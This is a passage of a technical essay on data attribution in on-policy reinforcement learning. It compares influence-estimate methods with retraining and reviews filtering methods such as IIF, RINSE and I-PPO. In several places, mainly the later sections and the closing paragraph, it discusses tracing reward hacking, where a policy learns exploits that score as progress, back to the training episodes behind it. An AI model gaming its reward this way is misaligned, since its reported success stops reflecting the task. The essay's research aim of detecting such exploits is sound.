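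If the bank deletes the same kind of record in every round, each deletion adds a new point while the earlier differences keep halving. The total approaches 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points, twice the effect of one round's deletion. For other values of $q$ below 1, the multiple is $1/(1-q)$:

| Factor per round | One deletion, five rounds later | Deletion in every round, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
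| 0.5 | 3% of its original effect | 2 times the one-round effect |
| 0.9 | 59% | 10 times |
| 1.1 | 161% | grows without limit |

With a factor of 1.1, a single deletion's effect would be 117 times as large after 50 rounds.

An effect that fades can still come mostly from changes in the later data. The bank fits each model from scratch, so the old prediction affects the new one only through customers' behavior, and the whole surviving difference is a sampling effect. If the bank reused the recorded data, as in fixed-rollout replay, the deletion would appear to have no effect on the next model.

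PPO and GRPO start each round from the previous round's parameters, so differences also carry over through the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues analyze a similar procedure that takes one gradient step per round. If the bank moves its prediction only a tenth of the way toward the observed default rate, 0.9 points of a 1-point difference carry over through the old prediction and 0.05 points return through the data, for a total of 0.95.

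Leaving out the 0.05 makes the estimate only about 10 percent too low after two rounds, but after 20 rounds the estimate is 0.12 points when the true difference is 0.36. The relative error grows exponentially, as Hu and colleagues warned, even though the effect itself is fading.

### Why policies are rarely near a stable point

Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning fits their framework, because the policy determines which states and actions appear in the data. But their guarantee requires a loss that curves upward everywhere. They show that without that curvature, retraining can alternate forever between two extreme models, however weakly the data depends on the model. The policy-gradient loss has no such curvature, and a policy that is still improving hasn't reached a stable point.

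In the bandit, the average update raises $\theta$ by $p(1-p)$. Differentiating shows that one round multiplies a small difference in $\theta$ by

$$1 + p(1-p)(1-2p)$$

This is 0.942 at $p = 0.622$, the total factor found earlier, and 1.096 at $p = 0.2$. Differences therefore grow while the policy picks action A less than half the time, and shrink once A is the more common choice. A policy learning many behaviors can be in both situations at once.

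Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, consider a harder case, in which the environment itself responds to the policy. For example, users may change their habits in response to a recommendation system. The researchers prove that repeated retraining converges if the objective includes a strong enough penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert d\rVert^2$, where $d$ lists the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. With $S$ states, discount factor $\gamma$, and sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for transitions, the condition is

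$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

For a grid with 16 states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed 153,600. With four actions per state, the penalty would then be at least 120,000. If rewards are at most 1 per step, the discounted return can't exceed 10, so the penalty would be far larger than any return the policy could achieve.

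In practice, much weaker penalties can be enough. In the grid experiments of Mandal and colleagues, one agent steered toward a goal while another could override its moves. Retraining with $\lambda = 1$ stabilized unless the second agent reacted too abruptly. Training with gradient steps converged when the steps were small and diverged when they were large. Mandal and colleagues caution that policy-gradient methods might not reach a stable point in a changing environment. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, describes other methods that slow retraining to prevent large jumps. PPO's limit on each update has a similar purpose.

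Later work extends the theory beyond small grids. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) proves convergence for a standard theoretical model of larger problems. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) lets the environment depend on its own previous state as well as on the policy. An episode's effect could then persist in users' habits after the policy had recovered. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods all aim for a stable policy, which may earn less reward than the best one.

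If the environment responds to the policy, an episode can also influence later data by changing the policy and, through it, how the environment behaves. RL-IF's sampling term leaves out this effect because its derivation assumes that the policy's parameters don't affect the environment's behavior. This could matter for a chatbot trained on feedback from people who adapt to it.

### The bound on the sampling effect

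Liu and colleagues give a theoretical argument that the sampling effect stays small. Let $C_i$ be the matrix that carries a small parameter change through the $i$th later round with both effects included, and let $A_i$ be the matrix for the optimization effect alone. They prove that after $h$ later rounds

$$\lVert C_h\cdots C_1 - A_h\cdots A_1\rVert \;\le\; \big(e^{\alpha}h^{\alpha}-1\big)\,\lVert A_h\rVert\cdots\lVert A_1\rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}$$

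Here $G$ is the largest gradient of any record's loss, $\Lambda$ is the largest curvature, and $\sqrt L$ measures how strongly the parameters affect the probability of the sampled data. $\eta_0$ is the learning rate in the first later round times the number of steps in that round. The bound requires $\eta_0\Lambda < 1$.

The factor in parentheses limits the size of the sampling effect relative to the optimization effect:

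| $\alpha$ | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 39% | 75% |
| 1 | 172% | 2,618% | 27,083% |

When $\alpha$ is small, the limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but this assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to $1/i$. If the bank's learning rate fell this way, the true difference after 20 rounds would be about 20 percent larger than an estimate that leaves out the sampling effect. With a constant learning rate, it is 195 percent larger. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for each control task, with no such decrease.

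Their measurements also suggest that Ant violates the condition $\eta_0\Lambda < 1$. The measured curvature is about 2,400 and the learning rate is 0.0001, so each step contributes 0.24. Training passes over each batch 20 times, which takes at least 20 steps, so the product is at least 4.8. If each minibatch held 64 records, there would be 1,280 steps and the product would be 307.

Training on HalfCheetah and FrozenLake can meet the condition if it takes at most 153 steps per round, which would require minibatches of at least 586 records on HalfCheetah and 137 on FrozenLake. The calculation is approximate for Ant and HalfCheetah because the theory assumes plain SGD, while training on those tasks uses Adam.

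When the condition is violated, the guarantee no longer holds, but the sampling effect may still be small. In a credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, training with one gradient step per round converged at low sensitivities, even though every sensitivity they tried exceeded their theoretical limit.

Even a small bound wouldn't settle whether a particular episode's effect on later data matters, because the right-hand side uses the largest amount by which the optimization effect could stretch *any* parameter change. If later updates nearly erase the change that one episode caused, most of the episode's remaining effect could still have come through later data.

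### What the experiments show

On Ant and HalfCheetah, the two versions of RL-IF had nearly identical LDS results, but for the reasons given earlier, this doesn't show that the true sampling effect is small. A direct measurement would compare resampled retraining with fixed-rollout replay for the same deletions. Liu and colleagues ran both kinds of retraining, but in separate experiments.

FrozenLake gave a different result. Liu and colleagues used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of deletions over two rounds, letting the changed policy generate new episodes. They then calculated the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects:

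| Method | Correlation, with standard error |
|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.54 ± 0.17 |
| RL-IF, optimization only | 0.46 ± 0.16 |
| RL-IF, full | 0.69 ± 0.04 |

The full version did best, beating the optimization-only version by 0.23. One would expect this if later data mattered, but the difference has a standard error of about 0.17 if the errors are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. TracIn, which doesn't follow a record past its own round, did at least as well as the optimization-only version.

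The improvement is also surprising. The main FrozenLake experiments used PPO's ratio with no KL penalty. If the deletion test did too, adding the sampling term counted changes in action probabilities twice, as explained earlier. The double counting may have happened to offset the missing changes in state visits, or the improvement may be noise.

To explain why the tasks differ, Liu and colleagues calculated a diagnostic ratio, $\eta\sqrt L/\Lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:

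| Task | $\Lambda$ | $\sqrt L$ | $\eta$ | $\eta\sqrt L/\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.005 | 0.0092 |
| HalfCheetah | 65 | 12.0 | 0.0001 | 0.000018 |
| Ant | 2,400 | 12.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0000005 |

FrozenLake's ratio is about 18,000 times Ant's, but this exaggerates the contrast. The learning rate multiplies both the sampling term and the curvature term in an update, so dividing the first by the second cancels it. Without the learning rate, FrozenLake's ratio is about 360 times Ant's. In flat directions, where the optimization factor is close to 1, $\eta\sqrt L$ is the better comparison, and it is only about 10 times as large for FrozenLake as for Ant.

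The ratio also differs from $\alpha$ in the bound, because higher curvature makes the ratio smaller but $\alpha$ larger. Liu and colleagues don't report $G$, so readers can't calculate $\alpha$. FrozenLake ranks first in all three comparisons, but three tasks are too few to establish a threshold for when the sampling term is worth including.

### The same term in meta-reinforcement learning

Researchers in meta-reinforcement learning, which trains policies to adapt quickly to new tasks, had already faced a similar problem. In 2017, Finn and colleagues introduced MAML, which looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which one or a few policy-gradient updates produce a good policy for a new task. The starting parameters affect the result both because the update starts from them and because they determine which episodes it learns from.

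The original implementation didn't properly credit those initial episodes, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, restored the missing term in a method called E-MAML. If $\tau$ stands for the initial episodes, $U(\theta,\tau)$ for the updated parameters and $R(\tau')$ for the return of a later episode $\tau'$, the gradient is

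$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{U(\theta,\tau)}(\tau')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau')\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

MAML uses only the left-hand term, which treats the initial episodes as fixed. The right-hand term makes initial episodes more likely if they lead to a good update, even if they earn little reward themselves. *MAME* (2019) describes the same two terms.

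Stadie and colleagues tested E-MAML in Krazy World, a grid whose rules change from task to task, so the agent has to explore to learn which tiles help and which kill it. E-MAML learned faster than MAML, but MAML eventually reached a comparable score, so the restored term seems to have mattered more for learning speed than for the final result. Stadie and colleagues expected the term to encourage exploration but call this interpretation an open question.

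Later that year, Rothfuss, Lee and colleagues (2018) argued in *ProMP* that existing methods either ignored credit for the initial episodes or assigned it naively. In their analysis, E-MAML's formulation assigned credit poorly, while MAML's could do better with a proper gradient estimate. *ProMP* therefore uses a new estimator designed to reduce noise.

Tang (2021), in *Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, shows that the variance of an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average, grows in proportion to the number of initial episodes, $N$. This is because the estimate multiplies the later return by a sum over all the initial episodes, each of which adds noise. Tang proposes a biased alternative whose variance falls as $1/N$ and whose bias falls as $1/\sqrt N$. Most practical methods already used some version of it, and Tang concludes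 that they had "accidentally" improved their performance by adding bias. *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) studies a compromise that multiplies the sampling term by an adjustable coefficient.

Leaving out the sampling term can improve an estimate even when the sampling effect is real, because the term adds variance. RL-IF keeps this variance from growing by multiplying each record's loss gradient only by the gradient of that record's own log-probability, then averaging over the minibatch. The average can still be noisy when a few unusual records account for most of the effect. If the optimization-only version gives more accurate scores on some task, noise in the sampling term could be the reason.

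### Where the sampling effect should be large

Liu and colleagues leave open when the sampling effect dominates. An obvious candidate is the case where a rare behavior reinforces itself. In the bandit, suppose action A starts at a probability of 1 percent, and the learning rate is small and each batch large, so training closely follows the average update. Deleting an early episode leaves the second run slightly behind the first. The second run then passes through the same values of $\theta$ as the first after a constant delay, so the gap between them is proportional to how fast $\theta$ is rising.

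That speed is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0099 at the start and 0.25 when A reaches 50 percent, so the gap becomes about 25 times as large. If we hold the recorded data fixed, the gap instead shrinks to about half its original size. An estimate without the sampling term would be too small by a factor of 50, the same factor by which the behavior has become more common.

The bandit has only one state, so with PPO's ratio the optimization term would already account for this growth. It would not account for the effect of an episode that leads the policy to new states. An optimization-only estimate is therefore most likely to fail under PPO when the policy is exploring.

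Sparse rewards make an episode's effect on later data larger because a batch with no successes may provide no learning signal. If a language model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and GRPO samples eight responses per group, about 8 percent of groups contain a correct response. If an early episode raises the solve rate to 2 percent, about 15 percent of groups do, so the problem provides a learning signal almost twice as often.

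RL-IF would often miss this effect because it estimates the sampling term from the recorded batch. If all eight recorded responses were wrong, their advantages are zero, so the estimated sampling effect is also zero. In the rare batch with a correct response, the estimate is very large. The estimates can therefore be right on average but of little use for explaining a single run.

With a language model, an investigator can check one step of the sampling effect without a full retraining. They repeat the update without the suspected episode, then calculate how likely the original and changed policies are to produce the exploiting responses recorded in the next round. If those responses are much less likely under the changed policy, the episode helped produce them, and an estimate that holds later data fixed omits that part of its influence.

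## How far ahead can an episode's effect be followed?

An estimate that stops after one round can get the sign of an episode's long-term effect wrong. Following the effect through later rounds gives an estimate of the long-term effect itself, but each extra training step adds error, and in an unstable run the error can become much larger than the effect.

### Records whose effect reverses

The measured effects of the LunarLander records mentioned earlier, for example, changed sign as Liu and colleagues lengthened the *horizon*, the number of rounds over which they followed each record.

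A record's effect can reverse sign even in a simple case. Suppose a record moves the parameters in two directions. The move in the first direction, where the loss curves steeply, lowers the target by 3, and later training halves that effect every round. The move in the second, where the loss is flat, raises the target by 1, and that effect lasts. The net effect is therefore −2 at first and +0.25 after two rounds.

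| Later rounds | Steep direction | Flat direction | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | +1 | −2 |
| 1 | −1.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.75 | +1 | +0.25 |
| 5 | −0.09 | +1 | +0.91 |

A local score would rate this record as harmful, and a filter would throw it away.

The LunarLander reversals may have a second cause. Liu and colleagues build the target from the policy at the end of the horizon, so lengthening the horizon also changes the target, and some records' influence may have changed sign for that reason. Repeating the test with a fixed target, such as the probability of firing an engine in a particular state, would separate the two causes.

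An example's influence can also reverse in supervised learning, where the target is fixed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned broad distinctions before fine ones. "Dog" helped it learn "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but made "sparrow" harder to learn once it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. In another test, they removed examples only during short stretches of training, and the removal did the most damage in the stretch where the estimated influence had peaked.

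### Agreement with retraining over five rounds

Liu and colleagues compared TracIn and RL-IF with fixed-rollout replay over horizons of one to five rounds. TracIn agreed closely with retraining at one round but failed at longer horizons, which is expected because its score has no term for later updates. RL-IF's agreement declined only slowly as the horizon grew.

RL-IF can therefore follow the optimization effect for a few rounds, but replay leaves the sampling effect untested.

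### Where the error comes from

The most detailed study of how these errors build up is the work on supervised training by Deng and colleagues, who had found that assuming SGD makes estimates much worse for models trained with AdamW. They sort the errors into three kinds:

- *Config-level* errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that actually ran.
- *Algorithm-level* errors come from approximations, mainly the linear extrapolation from a tiny change to a full removal.
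- *System-level* errors come from rounding and nondeterministic hardware, and they were small.

Assuming the wrong optimizer is the largest config-level error. For example, a formula derived for SGD can be badly wrong for Adam's first step, which divides each parameter's gradient by its own absolute value and so moves every parameter by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose a parameter's gradient is 0.5 and one example contributes 0.3 of it. The SGD formula predicts that removing the example will shrink the step by 60 percent, but Adam's step stays the same because the remaining gradient of 0.2 has the same sign.

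The corrected method, AdamW-influence, removes the example from the gradient and then tracks the parameters and Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square through every later step. This takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. For GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested, AdamW-influence raised the rank correlation with retraining from 0.37 to 0.73. The correction helps only when it matches the optimizer used in training. On a small digit classifier trained with plain SGD, at one learning rate, the SGD formula reached 0.94 and AdamW-influence only 0.45.

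RL-IF's low LDS on Ant and HalfCheetah could also be partly due to the optimizer, because RL-IF's derivation assumes SGD and those runs used Adam. Its correlations were much higher on FrozenLake, where training used SGD, although that task differs in many other ways. Repeating the Ant test with an Adam-aware version of RL-IF would show how much the optimizer matters.

With the optimizer corrected, most of the remaining error comes from the linear approximation. It grows with the learning rate. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, AdamW-influence's correlation with retraining fell from 0.67 to 0.28 as the rate rose twelvefold. It also grows with the number of steps left in training, and the two factors compound. The table gives the correlations for GPT-2 when Deng and colleagues doubled the training data, which also doubled the number of steps:

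| Learning rate | 48 steps | 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.00005 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.0001 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At the lowest rate, doubling the length of the run made almost no difference. At the highest, it halved the correlation.

Deng and colleagues derive a formula for the error that each step adds. Let $d$ be the estimated change in the parameters caused by the removal, $H$ the Hessian, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\hat v_i$ Adam's running average of the squared gradient for parameter $i$. The new error in that parameter is roughly proportional to

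$$\eta\left(\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_i}} + \frac{(Hd)_i^2}{\hat v_i}\right)$$

Both terms are quadratic in $d$, so an example that changes the parameters twice as much adds four times as much error. Scores are therefore least accurate for the examples an investigator most wants to find. The formula needs no retraining, and on digit classifiers its rankings correlated with the actual errors at 0.83 to 0.89. An investigator could use it to decide which scores to check by retraining.

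Deng and colleagues measured accuracy only on runs of tens of steps, and they leave open whether the same patterns hold in reinforcement learning. I expect the basic dependence on learning rate and run length to carry over, since RL-IF uses the same kind of linear approximation. But in reinforcement learning the training data changes as the policy does, which adds errors that their analysis doesn't cover.

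### Why derivatives through long runs explode

Unrolled differentiation multiplies an episode's effect by one matrix per training step. If that matrix stretches some direction even slightly, the product grows exponentially. The table shows what a constant factor does over 64 steps and over 9,600, which are the length of the window and of the whole run in RL-IF's language-model test:

| Factor per step | After 64 steps | After 9,600 steps |
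|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.53 | about $10^{-42}$ |
| 1.01 | 1.9 | about $3\times10^{41}$ |

No real effect can be that large, because a probability can't change by more than 1. The derivative may still be correct, but if so it describes only changes far smaller than removing an episode.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by adding a small, rapid wave, $0.1\sin(xw/\pi)$, to a gentle curve, where $w$ sets how rapid the wave is. The wave never changes the curve's height by more than 0.2, but at $w = 1{,}000$ its slope reaches 32. Extrapolating from that slope would predict a change of 32 for a shift of 1 in $x$.

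Computing the derivative more accurately doesn't stop it from exploding. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) attributes the explosion to chaotic dynamics, not numerical inaccuracy. Exact methods such as MAGIC therefore have the same limit, so they require training to respond smoothly to the data weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a smoothness check that needs only three training runs and no differentiation through training.

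### What averaging over runs can repair

Metz and colleagues differentiated through a physics simulation of Ant and through the training of a small digit classifier. With all randomness fixed, the loss became a jagged function of the parameters as the number of steps grew. Averaging the loss over many random draws smoothed it, but the variance of the derivatives across draws could still grow exponentially with the number of steps. For the classifier, they deliberately chose to show an unstable case, and many of the directions they tried were well behaved.

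When derivatives are averaged over $N$ runs, the random error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$. If a longer window makes the derivatives' standard deviation ten times as large, an investigator needs 100 times as many runs to get the same precision. Averaging can therefore handle moderate noise, but if the standard deviation grows exponentially with the window's length, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical.

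Averaging over many runs also can't recover a term that every run leaves out. In the two-round bandit, the average of the fixed-draw derivatives predicts a drop of 0.094 instead of 0.104 because each derivative omits the sampling effect.

Metz and colleagues suggest comparing the outcomes of slightly different runs instead of differentiating through them. These comparisons avoid the exploding product, but the number of runs needed grows with the number of things that vary. For data attribution, this amounts to retraining many times, leaving out a different subset of the data each time, which influence estimates are supposed to avoid.

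### How unstable training is in practice

Whether exploding derivatives are a real obstacle depends on how sensitive training is to small changes. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers that were identical except for a small change to the parameters of one, using the same random numbers for both. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to lead the pair to distinctly different solutions. The same change had much less effect when made just 0.5 percent of the way through training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar early chaotic phase.

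Training can be sensitive without differences growing exponentially. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the two networks grew more slowly, but in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025), small digit classifiers with a large learning rate separated exponentially for about 30 passes through the data.

The most encouraging result for language models is that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, although longer pre-training sometimes made language models less stable. An episode's effect is harder to follow in a robot policy that starts from random parameters, particularly if the episode is one of the earliest. These studies all used fixed datasets, so their results leave out the extra divergence from sampling different tokens or actions.

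### Choosing a window

A common remedy for exploding derivatives is to cut the calculation off after a fixed window of steps. When Metz and colleagues trained the simulated Ant robot by differentiating through 400 steps, the full derivative never produced a useful policy. With very short windows, the robot learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only with a narrow range of window lengths between these extremes.

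Deng and colleagues found a similar compromise when selecting training data. At each step, they scored 64 candidate examples by their estimated effect on validation loss $K$ steps later and kept the best 32. For a digit classifier, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. They tried no $K$ above 25, so the best value at the lowest rate may be higher.

Liu and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 10 rounds for filtering data on Ant and HalfCheetah. Results improved up to about five rounds, then leveled off and declined slightly at the longest horizons. They also tried ending a window early whenever the policy's average return fell, so that a weakened policy wouldn't serve as the reference for the scores. This did at least as well as a fixed horizon on all four tasks they tried, with the largest gains on Ant and BipedalWalker.

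After filtering, the method retrains on the recorded episodes, and a longer window makes those episodes less representative of what the retrained policy would do. That mismatch could cancel the benefit of better scores, so the plateau doesn't mean that an episode's influence ends after five rounds or that the scores stop being accurate there.

The method in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* compares each response's gradient with the average gradient of its minibatch and drops the response if the two point in opposing directions. The paper reports better training with both PPO and GRPO. Because the method doesn't look ahead, it avoids the errors of a long window, but it can't detect a response whose effect later reverses.

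With the five-round horizon, Liu and colleagues follow a record through an average of only two later rounds. They divide training into separate windows and score every record by its effect at the end of its own window, so they follow a record from the first round through four later rounds and a record from the last round through none. Their language-model test used windows of two rounds, or 64 gradient steps out of 9,600. In half the rounds of that test, they therefore followed records no further than the round's own update.

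Tracing an exploit in round 100 back to an episode in round 3 would require influence scores to stay accurate over far more rounds than any of these tests covered. A safer approach is to restart training from saved checkpoints to find the few rounds in which the exploit became likely, and then use influence scores within those rounds.

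## Does better training from filtered data show that the scores are right?

Most of the evidence for these attribution methods comes from filtering experiments. Researchers drop the data scored as harmful, and the policy learns faster or reaches a higher return. This is useful for training, but an investigator tracing a trait needs to know which episodes caused it, and filtering can improve training even when the scores don't identify those episodes correctly.

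### Filtering each round with IIF

Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), from Hu and colleagues, adds a filtering step to each round of PPO. After collecting a batch, it scores every record against $f^{\text{return}}$, drops some with negative scores, and updates the policy on the rest. The new policy then collects the next batch, so gains can build up over rounds.

Hu and colleagues tested IIF with three random seeds in FrozenLake, MiniGrid, Acrobot, Highway, LunarLander and BipedalWalker. It matched standard PPO's performance in 20 to 67 percent fewer rounds. Scoring took at most 0.25 seconds per round, less than the time saved by training on fewer records.

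They tried several filtering strengths and reported the best one for each environment. The best setting filtered out half of the negative-scored records in three environments, an eighth in MiniGrid and LunarLander, and a sixteenth in BipedalWalker. Choosing the best setting afterward makes the results look somewhat better, but every setting reduced the average number of rounds needed in the four environments with detailed figures.

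Dropping more records sometimes helped less. In LunarLander, IIF's average saving was 28 percent when it dropped an eighth of the negative-scored records, but only 9 percent when it dropped all of them. If each negative score marked a separate, real harm, dropping all of those records should have helped most. Hu and colleagues suggest that the effects of individual records aren't additive.

The experiments also included three simpler rules for choosing records. Randomly dropping about as many records as IIF does made training significantly worse than standard PPO. The advantage-based filter matched IIF in FrozenLake but failed in MiniGrid. The third rule, which trained more often on records where the value network's prediction error was large, nearly matched IIF in FrozenLake but learned more slowly than standard PPO in LunarLander. Simpler rules can therefore replace influence scores in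 a very easy task like FrozenLake, but they did not work in the harder ones.

### Looking ahead and rewinding with RINSE

RINSE, from Liu and colleagues, filters over several rounds at once. The earlier workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, had already selected data by reusing recorded batches. RINSE works as follows:

1. Train normally for up to five rounds and save the batches, stopping early if the return falls.
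2. Score every record by its estimated effect on the policy at the end of this window, using the optimization-only version of RL-IF.
3. Drop the records with the most negative scores.
4. Go back to the parameters from the start of the window and repeat the updates on the remaining records.

The second pass needs no new episodes. Liu and colleagues ran three seeds on each of six control tasks and compared RINSE with standard PPO, random filtering and IIF. All the filters used the same discard ratio, which they had chosen to suit IIF. The table gives the data and time needed to reach standard PPO's performance, as a percentage of what standard PPO needed:

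| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Time, IIF | Time, RINSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 110 | 103 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 75 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 76 | 90 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 95 | 68 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 95 | 89 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 133 | 116 |

In the reported experiments, RINSE needed 42.8 percent fewer rollouts on average. The time saving was smaller because scoring and the second pass also take time, and on Ant and FrozenLake RINSE took longer than standard PPO.

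RINSE also had the highest peak return on every task. On Ant it reached 1,643, compared with 862 for IIF and 734 for standard PPO. With three seeds, its lead over IIF is uncertain on any one task. The lead is less than two standard errors on Ant and less than one on HalfCheetah, LunarLander and Hopper.

### Conflicting results on detoxification

Both groups also trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, to write less toxic text. The model continued short prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and a toxicity classifier supplied the reward. A different classifier then measured the toxicity of the trained model's output on different prompts.

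In the test by Hu and colleagues, IIF needed 33 percent as many rounds and 17 percent as much time as standard PPO to match its reward. It went on to a higher reward, which it reached in about a quarter of the time that the full standard run took. Liu and colleagues found IIF only slightly faster than standard PPO per training step. In elapsed time, they found RINSE more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF, which suggests that IIF was roughly 1.5 times as fast as standard PPO. The comparable figure from Hu and colleagues is about six times.

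A biased reimplementation is an unlikely explanation, because four of the six researchers behind RINSE also worked on IIF. The two setups differed in many ways:

| | Original IIF test | Later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per round | 256 | 64 |
| Responses dropped by IIF | All with negative scores, about half the batch | 10%, apparently of those with negative scores |
| Gradient steps per unfiltered round | 1,024 | 32 |
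| Rounds | 109 | 300 |
| Form of PPO | Clipping and a KL penalty | KL penalty only |
| Trained parameters | No adapters mentioned | LoRA adapters |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |

The most important difference is probably the share of responses dropped. In the original test, IIF removed about 128 of 256 responses per round, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. Dropping any 128 responses would have saved at least as much time. If half the responses in the later comparison had negative scores, IIF removed only about 3 of 64, too few to save much time or change the update much.

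The two tests may also have used different target functions. In the original test, IIF did well with a target built for whole responses, which weights a response's log-probability by the advantage at its last token. With $f^{\text{return}}$, it learned quickly at first, but its final performance only matched standard PPO's. Liu and colleagues describe IIF as using $f^{\text{return}}$, so they may have tested it with the weaker target.

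The effect of the other differences is harder to predict. A harmful response can affect far more updates when training takes 1,024 steps on one batch instead of 32, so filtering could matter more. LoRA restricts how the model can change, and scores computed on the adapters alone may rank responses differently. Rerunning the later comparison with IIF dropping every negative-scored response would be an easy first check.

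Dropping so few responses may explain why IIF did little, but it makes RINSE's result more surprising. Each RINSE step took about 1.5 times as long as a standard one, so a threefold speedup means RINSE needed less than a quarter as many steps. Yet it dropped perhaps 6 of the 128 responses in each two-round window. Either those few responses were extremely harmful or the rewinding and retraining helped in some other way. A version that rewound in the same way but dropped random responses would distinguish between these explanations, but the detoxification results compare only standard PPO, IIF and RINSE.

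A third filtering method had a more modest effect. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, scored responses within one round against a validation set of eight prompts and dropped the lowest-scoring 15 percent. They trained two language models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, to be more harmless or more helpful. Averaged over tasks, the filter saved 18 to 22 percent of the training steps with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++. It saved about 25 percent on a prompt list that included mathematics and other topics, and about 18 percent on the two focused lists. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping responses to irrelevant prompts.

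### What the random control rules out

The random-filtering control shows that training on less data doesn't by itself explain the gains, so the scores must contain some information about which records to drop. Shu and colleagues found the same for language models solving reasoning problems. Their method, I-PPO, drops every response with a negative score and weights the others in proportion to their scores. Dropping half the responses at random did worse. Keeping the filter but weighting the remaining responses equally also did worse, so the size of the scores seems to matter as well as their sign.

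I-PPO significantly beat the other training methods in 36 of 45 settings, across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The standard errors come from running the trained model repeatedly, so they don't seem to include variation between training runs. I-PPO also learns from human-preferred solutions through its scores, while PPO and random filtering have no access to those solutions.

Influence scores don't have to be very accurate to beat random filtering. Suppose a batch has 600 records that each raise the return by 1 unit and 400 that each lower it by 1, so the update raises the return by 200 units. Dropping 100 random records removes about 60 helpful ones and 40 harmful ones, which cuts the gain to about 180. An influence filter that drops 60 harmful records and 40 helpful ones increases the gain to 220. This matches the published pattern, in which random filtering hurts and influence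 filtering helps, even though 40% of the records the filter drops are helpful.

On Ant, filtering improved training even though the same kinds of scores did poorly in the comparison with retraining. TracIn's LDS was 0.06, statistically indistinguishable from that of random scores, but IIF, which uses the same kind of score, needed 14 percent less data than standard PPO. RL-IF's LDS was only 0.19, yet RINSE more than doubled the peak return. Noise may have kept the LDS low, but good filtering results don't show that the scores predict individual effects.

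### Other ways a filter can help

A filter can improve training just by removing records with wrong advantages, like those found in FrozenLake. It can catch many of these errors by detecting that a record conflicts with the rest of its batch, without estimating how the record would affect later rounds or identifying which of the remaining records led the policy to learn a particular behavior.

Filtering can also act like a higher learning rate. In the earlier example of ten records, eight push a parameter up by 1 and two push it down by 1, so the average push is 0.6. Dropping the two that push down raises the average to 1. With plain SGD and a fixed minibatch size, training then takes a fifth fewer steps, but each is two-thirds larger, so the parameter moves a third further overall. Random filtering doesn't control for this because it leaves the average push at about 0.6, but a run of standard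 PPO with a higher learning rate would.

RINSE's gains from longer windows are harder to explain in these ways, because the one-round version also rewinds and retrains. The gains are some evidence that following a record into later rounds adds useful information, although longer windows also change which policy is the reference for the scores.

All of these tests count a higher return, reward or accuracy as success, so they are poorly suited to finding the source of reward hacking, because successful exploits count as progress under $f^{\text{return}}$. A filter could even drop honest attempts that push the policy away from those exploits.

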